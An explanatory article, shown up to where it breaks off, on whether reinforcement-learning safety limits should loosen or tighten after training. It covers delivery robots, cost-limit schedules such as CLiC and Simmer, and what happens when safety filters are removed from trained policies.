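# Should safety constraints on an AI system loosen after training?

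## What changes when an AI system leaves training

Most AI systems go through two phases. During *training*, a developer repeatedly changes the system's internal parameters to improve its behaviour. During *deployment*, people use the system for real work, either inside the organisation that built it (internal deployment) or outside it (external deployment). Each phase usually has its own *safety constraints*, which are limits on what the system may do or cause, separate from the goal that earns it reward. Some limits get stricter at release and others get looser. A robot can crash a thousand times in a simulator without harm, but one crash on a pavement may take the whole fleet off the street. A language model may be cut off from the internet during training and then be sold with a web browser. The choice of which limits to tighten or loosen depends on what else changes at release, and those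 changes don't always happen together.

### A delivery robot, from simulator to street

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries groceries along pavements. A neural network, a large mathematical function, turns the robot's camera images into steering and speed commands. The numbers inside the network, called its *weights*, determine what the robot does. The resulting rule for choosing an action in every situation the robot can meet is its *policy*.

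In *reinforcement learning* the robot acquires its policy by trial and error. A program scores every step with a number, the *reward*: say, one point for each metre closer to the customer and fifty for arriving. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally, it searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

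where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later reward count for less. Pedestrians do not appear in that sum. Unless the designer adds a penalty or a separate constraint, a policy that clips ankles on the way to a fast delivery scores very well.

The algorithm can't learn that an alley is quicker than the main road if the robot never enters the alley, so the robot has to explore. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define *exploration* as taking actions that don't seem ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 5 per cent and the robot chooses ten times a second, it makes a random move about every two seconds. This is harmless in a simulator but not beside a busy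 road, and epsilon-greedy has no way to distinguish the two. Amodei and colleagues point out that more sophisticated exploration may be even worse, because a bad plan that the robot follows consistently can do more damage than a random move.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights (*checkpoints*). When one performs well enough, the developer loads it onto real robots. If the weights don't change during use, the robot runs a *frozen model*. *UrbanVerse* (2025) did roughly this when it trained a policy by reinforcement learning in simulated streets and then ran it, with no further training, on a Coco delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. The test covered 16 real places new to the policy, with routes averaging 24.6 metres. *UrbanVerse* also sent the Coco robot on a 337-metre trip through public streets, following GPS points ten metres apart, with a person able to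 take over remotely at any moment.

### Four properties behind two words

Calling the robot "in training" usually implies that its weights are changing, its mistakes do little harm, barriers confine it, and its inputs come from a source the developer knows. Calling it "deployed" suggests the opposite of all four. The two words are useful because these conditions often occur together, but any one of them can change without the others.

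| Property | Usual picture of training | Usual picture of deployment | A case that breaks the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change constantly | Stay fixed | An operator updates its robots every night from that day's deliveries |
| Cost of a mistake | Low, and expected early on | High | A robot learning on real hardware breaks an axle or hits a passer-by |
| Confinement | Simulator or closed yard | Open street | OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model, used the web during its training |
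| Inputs | A fixed or well-understood mix | Shift in ways nobody foresaw | A robot improves enough to reach streets it never got to before, in the middle of training |

The amount that a model's weights change varies both during and after training. Developers commonly make each adjustment smaller as training goes on, so a nearly finished policy barely changes, while *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of data) can alter a released model considerably. Some people argue that *continual learning*, a lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour through its experience in use, removes the line between training and deployment.

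The harm a mistake can do depends on where the AI system learns. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish two modes. In the first, the agent learns in a simulator or from stored data and starts work afterwards, so nothing it does while learning can hurt anyone. In the second, it learns while operating in the real world. Developers resort to this because good simulators are scarce for tasks like driving, where the physics is complicated and there is little data on the specific task. A less visible version of this occurs in offices when a company uses a half-trained model for its own important work while training continues, and the model's errors end up in real code.

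Confinement is often partial. The Coco robot made its 337-metre trip on public streets, though with a person ready to take control.

The usual worry about inputs is that those a system meets after release, such as on a real street, will differ from those in the simulator. Amodei and colleagues warn that a system facing unfamiliar inputs may perform badly and also wrongly rate its own performance as good, so no alarm goes off. But a good deal of this shift can happen before release, because a policy meets new situations as it improves during training. A policy that at first can't get past the nearest kerb may later learn to do so and meet dogs and roadworks for the first time, months before release.

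Whoever writes the rules should tie each one to the property that justifies it. Suppose a company's policy permits random exploratory moves "during training" because its robots train in a simulator, where a collision does no damage. If the company later retrains the robots every night on the day's street deliveries, their weights are still changing, so by one common meaning of the word they are in training. But they now move through real streets, so the reason for the permission no longer applies.

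### Why limits might loosen, and why they might tighten

The argument for loosening is that a robot needs strict limits while it is learning, because it is bad at its task and deliberately tries actions that may not work. When training ends, the developer can switch off this exploration so that the robot takes the best action it has found, and can judge the robot by its record of trips. Keeping the strict limits would also make a competent robot less useful. For example, a grocery delivery robot that had to stop three metres short of every road could make few deliveries.

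Control theory offers a more exact version. Yang and colleagues work with a *feasible zone*, the set of situation-action pairs from which the robot can always continue without breaking a constraint. The zone has to account for the worst outcome possible under the robot's model of the world. Suppose the robot must stay out of the road, and stopping on wet paving might take anything from one metre to three. It must then brake three metres from the road. If measurements narrow the range to between one metre and one and a half, it can wait until it is a metre and a half away. The robot has more freedom even though the constraint hasn't changed.

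The available data limit this kind of loosening. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone can grow only if observations made inside it carry information about what lies outside, which requires the environment to vary smoothly. Stopping distance varies smoothly with speed, but a network's reading of a traffic light next to a bright billboard may change abruptly.

A record of completed trips can also make a robot look safer than it is. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports tests of a wheeled robot trained by imitation instead of reward. The tests used four routes of 20 to 400 metres, by day and by night, and on each route a pedestrian walked across the robot's path twice. The robot reached its goal 90 per cent of the time and avoided the pedestrian 76 per cent of the time, a large improvement on an existing system, CityWalker,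 which scored 55 and 18 per cent in the same test. On the longest route a human operator took over 4 times, against 19 for CityWalker. But a company that looked only at how often the robot reached its goal might relax its limits, when what matters to people on foot is how often it avoids them.

People who want limits to tighten at release can point to an accident in Tallinn. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing there against a red light and a city bus braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). None of them were using the delivery service. In a simulator, the same error would only have lowered the robot's reward. Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement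 and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. While it investigated, Starship tightened the limits on its deployed robots by routing them away from the junction.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) disputes the premise that exploration ends at release. Owners often want a deployed system to keep learning, so it will sometimes take actions other than the best it knows, and a few of those could be catastrophic. The developer also has less control over the data the system learns from after release, so it may pick up harmful habits. Even a system that has stopped exploring carries some risk, because no amount of practice in a sandbox rules out an extremely harmful action outside it.

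Much of the disagreement comes from focusing on different parts of expected harm, which is roughly the chance of an error per crossing, times the number of crossings, times the damage an error does. Training lowers the chance of an error, while release raises the number of crossings and the damage. Suppose a robot in a closed yard makes 500 crossings a day and gets one in a hundred wrong. After training it gets only one in ten thousand wrong, and the company releases a fleet that makes 50,000 crossings a day. There are still five errors a day, but they now happen in traffic, where each can do more damage. Testing would be unlikely to have revealed the problem, because a hundred crossings without an error rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 3 per cent.

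### Safe while learning, or safe once learned

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish between two safety requirements. *Safe exploration* requires the agent to stay within its limits the whole time it is learning. *Safe deployment* requires only that the finished policy stay within them, whether or not the agent did so during training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did much to put safe exploration on the wider AI safety agenda. They listed it as one of five problems and considered it arguably the most studied of them. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The usual fix in 2016 was to hard-code responses to known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter might drop its learned policy and climb whenever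 it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this was adequate where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but hopeless for an agent running a power grid.

They sketched three other approaches. An agent can explore freely where even the worst action is recoverable, like a quadcopter flying high above the ground. A person can approve risky actions, although the agent may take too many, or act too fast, for anyone to judge them. Or the agent can learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. Under this last proposal, the limits tighten when the agent leaves the simulator, while it is still learning.

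Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, turned the distinction into a formula. Say that training produces a series of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_K, that C(π) is the constraint violation to expect from policy π, and that d is the amount of violation the designer allows. Then

- safe deployment requires C(π*) ≤ d for the finished policy π* only;
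- safe exploration requires C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K.

Safe exploration is harder to achieve than safe deployment, and Xu and colleagues note that less has been written about it. They take safe deployment as their default.

Neither formula loosens the limit when learning ends. Under safe deployment, the limit tightens, because the agent has no binding limit during training and must stay within d afterward. Under safe exploration, d stays the same throughout, but the agent can do more within it as its knowledge improves. An argument for raising d itself after training would have to come from outside these formulas.

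"Safe deployment" also guarantees less than its name suggests, because the formula measures C in the agent's training environment. If real streets differ from the simulator, a policy can satisfy the formula and still run a red light.

Recent work on safe exploration takes the strict reading. Yang and colleagues require every intermediate policy to be safe, and they assume that the agent cannot avoid danger by stopping partway through a task. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, accept mediocre performance during learning but no breach of the safety limit. Their agent starts with a cautious backup policy, which might come from a simulator or from old data. It tries new behaviour and switches to the backup whenever a pessimistic forecast shows that continuing could reach the safety limit. They prove that the limit then holds with high probability in every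 learning episode, provided that the backup is safe and the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound. They tested the method in simulation and on physical hardware. They also describe the agent as "deploying" a policy in each episode, so deployment, as they use the word, happens repeatedly during training.

### Limits on actions, containment and misuse safeguards

So far "limit" has mostly meant a *limit on actions*, such as a speed cap, a ban on crossing at red, or a ceiling on how hard a robot arm may press. For a language model agent, it might be a rule against deleting files without permission. These limits concern what the system itself does, through error or a badly learned policy.

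*Containment* restricts what the system can reach. The walls of a test yard contain a robot, and a computing environment with no internet connection contains a language model. Containment does not depend on the policy being good, so it is valuable early in training, when nobody knows what the policy will do. It also limits useful work. A delivery robot has to leave the yard, so developers must remove some containment at release, but they can keep a milder form, such as a map that omits one junction in Tallinn.

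*Misuse safeguards* stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. The robot's equivalent would be a check on what senders put in the box. A perfectly obedient system needs these safeguards as much as an unreliable one, perhaps more. They matter little while only the developer's own staff can use the system, but become much more important once the public can.

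A single release can affect the three kinds of constraint differently. A developer that releases a language model with a browser and a new filter for questions about weapons has loosened the model's containment and tightened its misuse safeguards, but may not have changed the rule about deleting files.

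## How much violation to allow while a system learns

A developer can hold every policy to the limit d, as safe exploration requires, hold only the finished policy to it, or set one limit for training and another for release. Using separate limits can produce a more capable system, but it allows extra violations during training. Whether those violations are acceptable depends on how large they are and who they affect.

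### Limits on average cost

Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. This is a model of a task that lists the situations a system can meet, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a reward and a *cost* for every step. For the delivery robot, the cost might be 1 for each step with a wheel in the road and 0 for every other step. Write J(π) for the total reward to expect from policy π and, as before, C(π) for its expected cost, both discounted by γ. The training algorithm then has to

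maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the *cost limit*. A task with several kinds of harm has several costs, each with its own limit.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) warn in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that putting a large penalty in the reward for violating a constraint often hinders learning and leads to policies that break the constraint anyway.

A limit on C(π) restricts only an average. Without discounting, a robot that makes nine clean trips and then spends 50 steps in the road on the tenth meets a limit of 5. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions, and adds a check on each action with a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. Discounting also hides harm that happens later. If γ is 0.99, a step in the road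 at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. At ten steps a second, a robot that drove well for a minute and badly afterwards would show almost no cost. For this kind of task, some researchers add up costs without discounting.

The choice of d also needs care, because a limit that suits one task can stop a system from learning another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same limit of 20 to six simulated tasks. On two of them, pushing an object and pressing a button, rewards fell to near zero for all four methods compared, although most of the methods did well on the other four tasks.

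### A looser limit in training and a strict one at release

In the set-up that Shperberg and colleagues propose, a system trains for B episodes (complete attempts at the task) under a limit d_t, then works under a limit d_d that is no higher than d_t. The environment, actions, rewards and costs are the same in both phases. In a simulator, the developer can set d_t to infinity, which removes the constraint during training. The goal is still to find the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy d_d.

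Their example is a rescue worker who can survive three minutes in freezing water but practises in warmer water, where fifteen minutes is safe. The warmer water makes each minute less dangerous, but the mathematics leaves this out, since raising d_t only permits more minutes. Whoever sets d_t therefore has to check that violations really are less dangerous during training.

A small grid world shows why the extra minutes might help. An agent must reach a goal on the far side of a river, the crossing takes at least five steps in the water, and the limit is five. The best policy is to walk straight across. Shperberg and colleagues tried two standard algorithms under this limit:

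- *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) changes the policy a little at each update, and picks the change that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
- *PPO-Lagrangian* subtracts a price for each unit of cost from the reward and adjusts the price as training goes on.

Both ended with an agent that stayed on its starting tile, probably because an untrained agent moving at random nearly always spends more than five steps in the water before it finds the goal. It is penalized long before it is rewarded, and it can avoid the penalty by standing still.

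*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) works out how severe this problem can be. Its agent makes H choices between left and right and earns a reward only if it stays within a budget, which requires choosing left every time. An agent that starts with random choices needs 2^H attempts on average to succeed once. If the budget instead starts loose enough for half the attempts to succeed and tightens as the policy improves, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to H³. For 30 choices, 2^H is about a billion and H³ is 27,000, though the second figure leaves out a constant factor. The proof relies on the paths using steadily more of the budget from leftmost to rightmost, so that every tightening moves the agent toward the all-left path. Real tasks may not have this structure.

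Shperberg and colleagues call their own method the *Cost-Limit Curriculum*, or CLiC. It can wrap around any algorithm that accepts a cost limit. If p is the fraction of training completed, the limit at that moment is

d_d + w(p) × (d_t − d_d),

where the weight w(p) falls from 1 to 0. They tried three fixed schedules. The limits below are for d_t = 25 and d_d = 5.

| Schedule | w(p) | Limit halfway through training | Average limit over training |
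|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − p | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Cosine | cos(90° × p) | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Exponential | (e^(−p) − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−1)) | 12.6 | 13.4 |

With any of the three, both algorithms found the way across the river.

A second grid gave the opposite result. Here the agent may enter only one river tile, and a dry route leads around the water. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found the dry route when they trained under the strict limit from the start. With each of the three schedules, both settled on a policy that broke the deployment limit. The loose limit allowed a shortcut through the river, and an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps may never switch to the long detour once it has learned the shortcut.

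Shperberg and colleagues therefore designed a fourth schedule that responds to the agent's progress. It compares average reward and cost over two successive windows of episodes. If either has changed by more than 10 per cent, the schedule treats the policy as unsettled and leaves the limit unchanged. If the policy has settled within the limit, the limit drops to slightly below the cost the agent incurs. If the policy has settled above the limit, the method adds random noise to the agent's actions to help it escape that behaviour. This schedule found the dry route with both algorithms. But the limit never falls while the policy remains unsettled, so a developer using it also needs a deadline for reaching d_d.

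### Evidence from larger tasks

Shperberg and colleagues also tested the schedules in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to push a box, reach a goal or press a button in a space crowded with hazards, and each step with an unsafe event counted as 1 toward the limit. Training took up the first 95 per cent of 10 million steps, and the deployment limit applied to the rest. They ran every combination five times. The table gives the improvement in reward over the same algorithm trained under the strict limit throughout, as a range across the three tasks.

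| Schedule | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Responsive | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The support for the method comes from the PPO-Lagrangian figures, because those policies met the deployment limit. CPO policies often broke it, with or without a schedule, so the gains in the right-hand column come partly from policies that a developer shouldn't release. The largest percentages should also be read with some caution, because a ninefold gain can mean that the strictly trained robot had barely learned the task.

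CPO has missed its limit elsewhere, so setting d doesn't ensure that the policy respects it. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested CPO on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The robot finished at 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the limit, and fell more often over the whole of training than it did under an algorithm with no constraint.

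A test on a language model shows the value of tightening the limit before release. Tzannetos and colleagues trained a small mathematics model to solve word problems within a strict limit on the length of its answers. On one set of problems, the model trained with no length limit got 91 per cent right but never within the limit, so it would have failed completely at release. Training under the strict limit from the start produced 61 per cent correct answers within it, and tightening the limit gradually produced 74 per cent. Relaxing the limit during training is unusually easy to justify here, because an overlong answer wastes some computing time but harms nobody.

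### What the extra violation adds up to

When training happens in the real world, the developer needs to know the total cost of a schedule as well as its final limit. Shperberg and colleagues derive an upper bound for CPO with a linear schedule:

total cost ≤ B × (d_t + d_d) / 2 + the sum of an error term over all B episodes.

The main term is the average limit times the number of episodes. With 1,000 episodes, d_t = 25 and d_d = 5, the average limit is 15 and the term is 15,000 units. Keeping the strict limit of 5 throughout would give 5,000. The same calculation gives about 17,700 for the cosine schedule and 13,400 for the exponential one. This matches the order Shperberg and colleagues observed among the fixed schedules, where cosine added the most cost during training and exponential the least.

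A developer can also start from the total violation it will accept and work out the schedule. If that total is 10,000 units over 1,000 episodes, the limit can average at most 10 units per episode, so a linear schedule that ends at 5 can start no higher than 15.

The error term is there because CPO predicts the next policy's cost from data it gathered with the current policy, and the prediction may be wrong. In each episode the cost can exceed the limit by up to

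√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ caps how far one update can move the policy, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any situation, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose all later ones. Small updates keep the error term down, but dividing by (1 − γ)² can make it very large. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the error term is about 140 units per episode, or 140,000 over all of training. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 100 whatever the robot does, so with these values the bound guarantees nothing. The main term is still useful for comparing schedules, but the developer has to measure costs as they occur to find out whether training is staying within its budget.

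In a simulator, the extra 10,000 units use some of the developer's computing time. On a street, they amount to nearly three hours in traffic, if a unit is one second with a wheel in the road and we ignore discounting. Drivers and bus passengers bear most of that risk, as they did in Tallinn, and they gain little from the better policy that may result. In a closed yard, the risk is mainly to the developer's own hardware and staff.

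A shorter relaxed period can reduce the total amount of unsafe behaviour allowed. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, start with a limit of 50 and lower it linearly to 25 over the first 15 per cent of training. If episodes are of equal length, this permits 7.5 per cent more unsafe behaviour over the whole run than a constant limit of 25 would. Spreading the same decline over all of training would permit 50 per cent more. They relax the limit early because the system's predictions of future unsafe behaviour are unreliable at first, so a strict limit would penalise harmless behaviour. Without the relaxed period, the robot learned more slowly at first in an easier Safety Gym task and earned much lower rewards in a harder one. Those comparisons rest on three runs each, but they suggest that a brief relaxation can provide much of the benefit.

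### Schedules that start strict

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, a method that starts training with a safety budget stricter than the final one and then raises it. In Safety Gym, the budget per episode rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. If each stage lasts equally long, the average budget is 17.5, so 1,000 episodes permit 17,500 units of violation, compared with 25,000 under a constant budget of 25.

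The choice came from the observation that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. Sootla and colleagues suggest that a policy can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe and then explore with a larger budget. Simmer also gives the policy its remaining budget as an input, so a robot that has already used four of its five permitted seconds in the road can act more carefully than one that has used none.

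The budget can be adjusted during training instead of following a fixed schedule. One version of Simmer raises or lowers it based on the current gap between observed violation and the planned budget, along with the sum of past gaps. Another learns by trial and error when to raise, hold or lower it. Both versions reduced the number of attempts that broke the constraint in a task where a pendulum had to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles.

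In Safety Gym, Simmer earned about the same rewards as a similar algorithm with a constant budget and generally violated safety constraints less during training. When a simple robot had to reach a goal, Simmer incurred about 1.8 units of cost (the benchmark's measure of violations) per hundred steps, compared with 2.5 for the constant budget. Simmer needs more training data because it learns a series of safe policies before the final one. It also can't prevent an initial burst of violations, since the agent starts out not knowing what is dangerous.

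CLiC and Simmer have opposite schedules, but they conflict less than that suggests because they have different goals. CLiC is designed to maximize reward after release, and it allows violations in training up to d_t. Simmer is also meant to reduce violations during training. Shperberg and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where a tighter limit during training could help, and their schedules never rise, so their results can't show that loosening first is better in general.

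In some tasks, starting with a strict constraint also improves the finished policy. Daneshmand and colleagues let a simulated robot move freely only within a certain distance of its normal upright posture. Outside that region, a recovery controller, a kind of safety filter, takes over and tries to bring the robot back. The region starts small and widens during training. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, a region that was wide from the start led to 29 times as many falls as the widening one (30,305 against 1,058) and about a tenth of the reward. There was no such gap on the Go1, another simulated robot. On the Go1, a constant region of half the full width gave almost the same reward as the widening one with fewer falls (390 against 830), so a developer who found the right constant width would have done better.

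These results depend on already having a recovery controller, and training one causes falls too. On Ant, ordinary training caused 43 times as many falls as the whole method when Daneshmand and colleagues left out the falls from training the controller, but only twice as many when they included them.

Whether the limit should be loose or strict early in training seems to depend on what stops the agent from learning. In the river grid, the strict limit kept the agent from ever reaching the reward, so relaxing it helped. Ant kept falling over, which ended each attempt before it could learn to walk, and a small permitted region kept it upright for longer.

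### When a looser training limit is justified

The clearest justification for allowing more violations during training is that they do little or no harm there. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in an extended abstract with the same title, name two settings where this is so, a fast, accurate simulator and a laboratory with extra supervision. The developer should be able to say what harm one unit of violation represents in the training environment and who suffers it. If members of the public do, the promise of better performance later is a weak reason to allow more violations now.

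There should also be evidence that the strict limit is holding the system back. In a simulator, this is easy to check by training one copy under d_d from the start and another with a schedule, then comparing them. The comparison matters because in the second river grid, only the relaxed copies were unsafe.

Whatever the schedule, training should reach the limit d_d well before release. The developer should then test the checkpoint it plans to release against d_d on new episodes. A checkpoint that exceeds d_d should stay in training, even if its reward is high. Because d_d limits an average, the developer should also report the worst episodes and any single action that could cause serious injury.

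When a system trains in the real world, a looser limit is defensible only if the possible damage is minor and repairable, the people exposed to it have agreed, and the developer has set in advance the total violation it will allow and will stop training when the measured total reaches it. If any of these conditions is not met, the post-training limit should apply from the first episode. Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, take this approach for settings where mistakes have severe consequences, using an automatic instructor that intervenes before the learner breaks a constraint. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the policy to satisfy the constraints under every model in a set of plausible models of the environment. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions,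 the system stays safe with high probability throughout learning, and they tested the method in simulation and on physical robots.

A rule for the delivery robot could therefore allow d_t = 25 in the simulator and require d_d = 5 everywhere else, including during any later training on the street.

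## Whether a safety filter used in training can be removed afterwards

A cost limit restricts violations only on average. To stop individual unsafe actions, a developer can add a *safety filter* (also called a shield or *run time assurance*), a component outside the policy that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A filter can protect a robot while it learns, and the developer may want to remove the filter once the robot performs well. But a policy trained with a filter can become good at its task without learning where the safety limit is.

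### How a filter works

At every step, four things happen:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the system to predict where that action leads.
3. If the result is safe, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. If not, it substitutes a safe action, often the one closest to the proposal.

Suppose a cart on a straight track is at 0.9 m and must not pass 1 m, and that it can change speed only once every 0.1 seconds, but does so instantly. The highest safe speed is (1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 1 m/s. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s unchanged but reduces proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 m/s to 1 m/s.

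A real cart has momentum. If its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second, it needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s. A filter that checked only the next position would let the cart reach the 1 m mark at full speed, with no safe action left. A sound filter therefore has to keep the cart inside its feasible zone, where it can always continue safely.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to check this. An *explicit* filter uses a formula for the zone that engineers worked out beforehand. An *implicit* filter simulates a backup controller taking over after the proposed action, and intervenes if the backup could not keep the system safe. Filters also differ in how they intervene. A *simplex* filter hands control to the backup, while an *active set-invariance filter* makes the smallest correction that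 keeps the system safe, as in the cart example.

### Why a filter can hide the limit from the policy

The three fast proposals all move the cart 10 cm and earn the same reward, so the training algorithm cannot distinguish them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward from each action, and shift the policy towards actions the critic scores higher. An accurate critic gives 1.5, 3 and 10 m/s the same score, so training does not shift a proposal of 10 m/s back towards 1 m/s. The 10 m/s proposal causes no violation while the filter is on, but if the developer removes the filter, it moves the cart a metre in the next tenth of a second, to 1.9 m.

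In two or more dimensions, the policy can still learn which way to move along the barrier, because the filter hides only how hard the policy pushes against it.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two designs. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns about the unfiltered proposals, and the filter influences learning only through its effects. The other makes the filter the last stage of the policy, so gradients pass back through it during training. In this second design the critic scores only safe actions, but the aliasing reappears in the gradient. Lowering the cart's proposal from 10 to 9.9 m/s leaves the filter's output at 1 m/s, so the derivative of the output with respect to the proposal is zero, and training again provides no signal to change the proposal.

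The best achievable reward is provably the same in both designs. For algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution and whose critic scores only situations, every training update is also identical, so the choice of design makes no difference. The choice matters for algorithms that output a single action. The zero derivative in the second design always blocks their learning, while the flat critic in the first is a problem only to the extent that the critic is accurate, because a slightly wrong critic may happen to slope the right way.

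The experiments are consistent with this. Markgraf and colleagues trained policies to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadcopter, steer around obstacles and manage a building's energy use, with seven runs for each combination. With TD3, an algorithm that outputs a single action, the first design did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, and several runs of the second design never settled on a good policy.

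The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, the cart's three proposals would receive penalties of 0.25, 4 and 81, so the algorithm can distinguish them. Similar corrections also helped the second design. With the better of the two, it matched or beat the penalised first design on every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Choosing the weight takes care, because large penalties in the first design sometimes made the pendulum policy much worse.

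A developer who plans to remove the filter should prefer the correction that can move proposals inside the safe set. The other correction can push them only as far as the edge, and a policy that aims exactly at the edge has no margin for error.

### What happens when the filter comes off

Hamilton and colleagues directly tested removing the filter after training. They trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups, with ten random starting points for each set-up, and ran every trained agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

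Some agents depended heavily on the filter. Agents trained with an implicit simplex filter and PPO, an algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy, docked in two dimensions 92 per cent of the time with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. When training included a small penalty for each filter intervention, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent. In three dimensions the penalised agents did as well without the filter (92 per cent) as with it (89 per cent), and the pendulum agents never needed it. Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a developer can't infer from one trained policy that the next will work without the filter.

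An explicit simplex filter gave better docking rates, but the violation counts reveal something the docking rates hide. These are the results for PPO in two dimensions:

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps in violation per attempt, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
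| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, its corrections recorded as the agent's own actions | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as well once the filter was removed. But without it they broke a speed limit in two thirds of their steps, more often than agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Training with the filter had not taught them to keep to the limit. Training with the penalty did, and it worked about equally well with or without a filter.

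The failure in the bottom row seems to come from recording the wrong action for the algorithm. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that algorithms like PPO must learn from the action the policy proposed, while algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour, such as SAC, may record the corrected one. In the pendulum task, recording corrections ruined PPO but did not harm SAC. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence on the filter less common with SAC, but SAC hardly ever docked successfully, so most of that evidence comes from the pendulum task.

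### Training a policy to manage without the filter

Later work confirms that a filter alone teaches an agent little about safety. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated agent to cross a space with obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
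| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The safety reward penalises proposals that would break the limit and proposals far from what the filter would allow. It accounts for nearly all of the improvement seen once the filter was removed. Training with the filter as well raised success by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the agent's motion (91.7 against 87.6 per cent), and it also prevented violations during training. Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

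Yang, Werner and colleagues then used the combined method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, and ran it without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed 30 cm steps that made a policy trained without the method stumble. They left the filter out because on hardware it has to rely on noisy estimates of the robot's position, while in simulation the exact position is available.

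Penalizing an agent when a shield blocks its actions does not always prevent it from depending on the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a version of the game Snake, and some lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action. When all the agents played without a shield, those that had trained without one still did best. Hamilton and colleagues did not settle how the size of the penalty affects dependence, so a developer has to test for dependence in each case.

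Another approach is to withdraw the filter gradually. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one version they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes. In another they applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so that the agent occasionally suffered the consequences of an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most of them. Over 5,000 episodes they counted these violations, averaged across the tasks:

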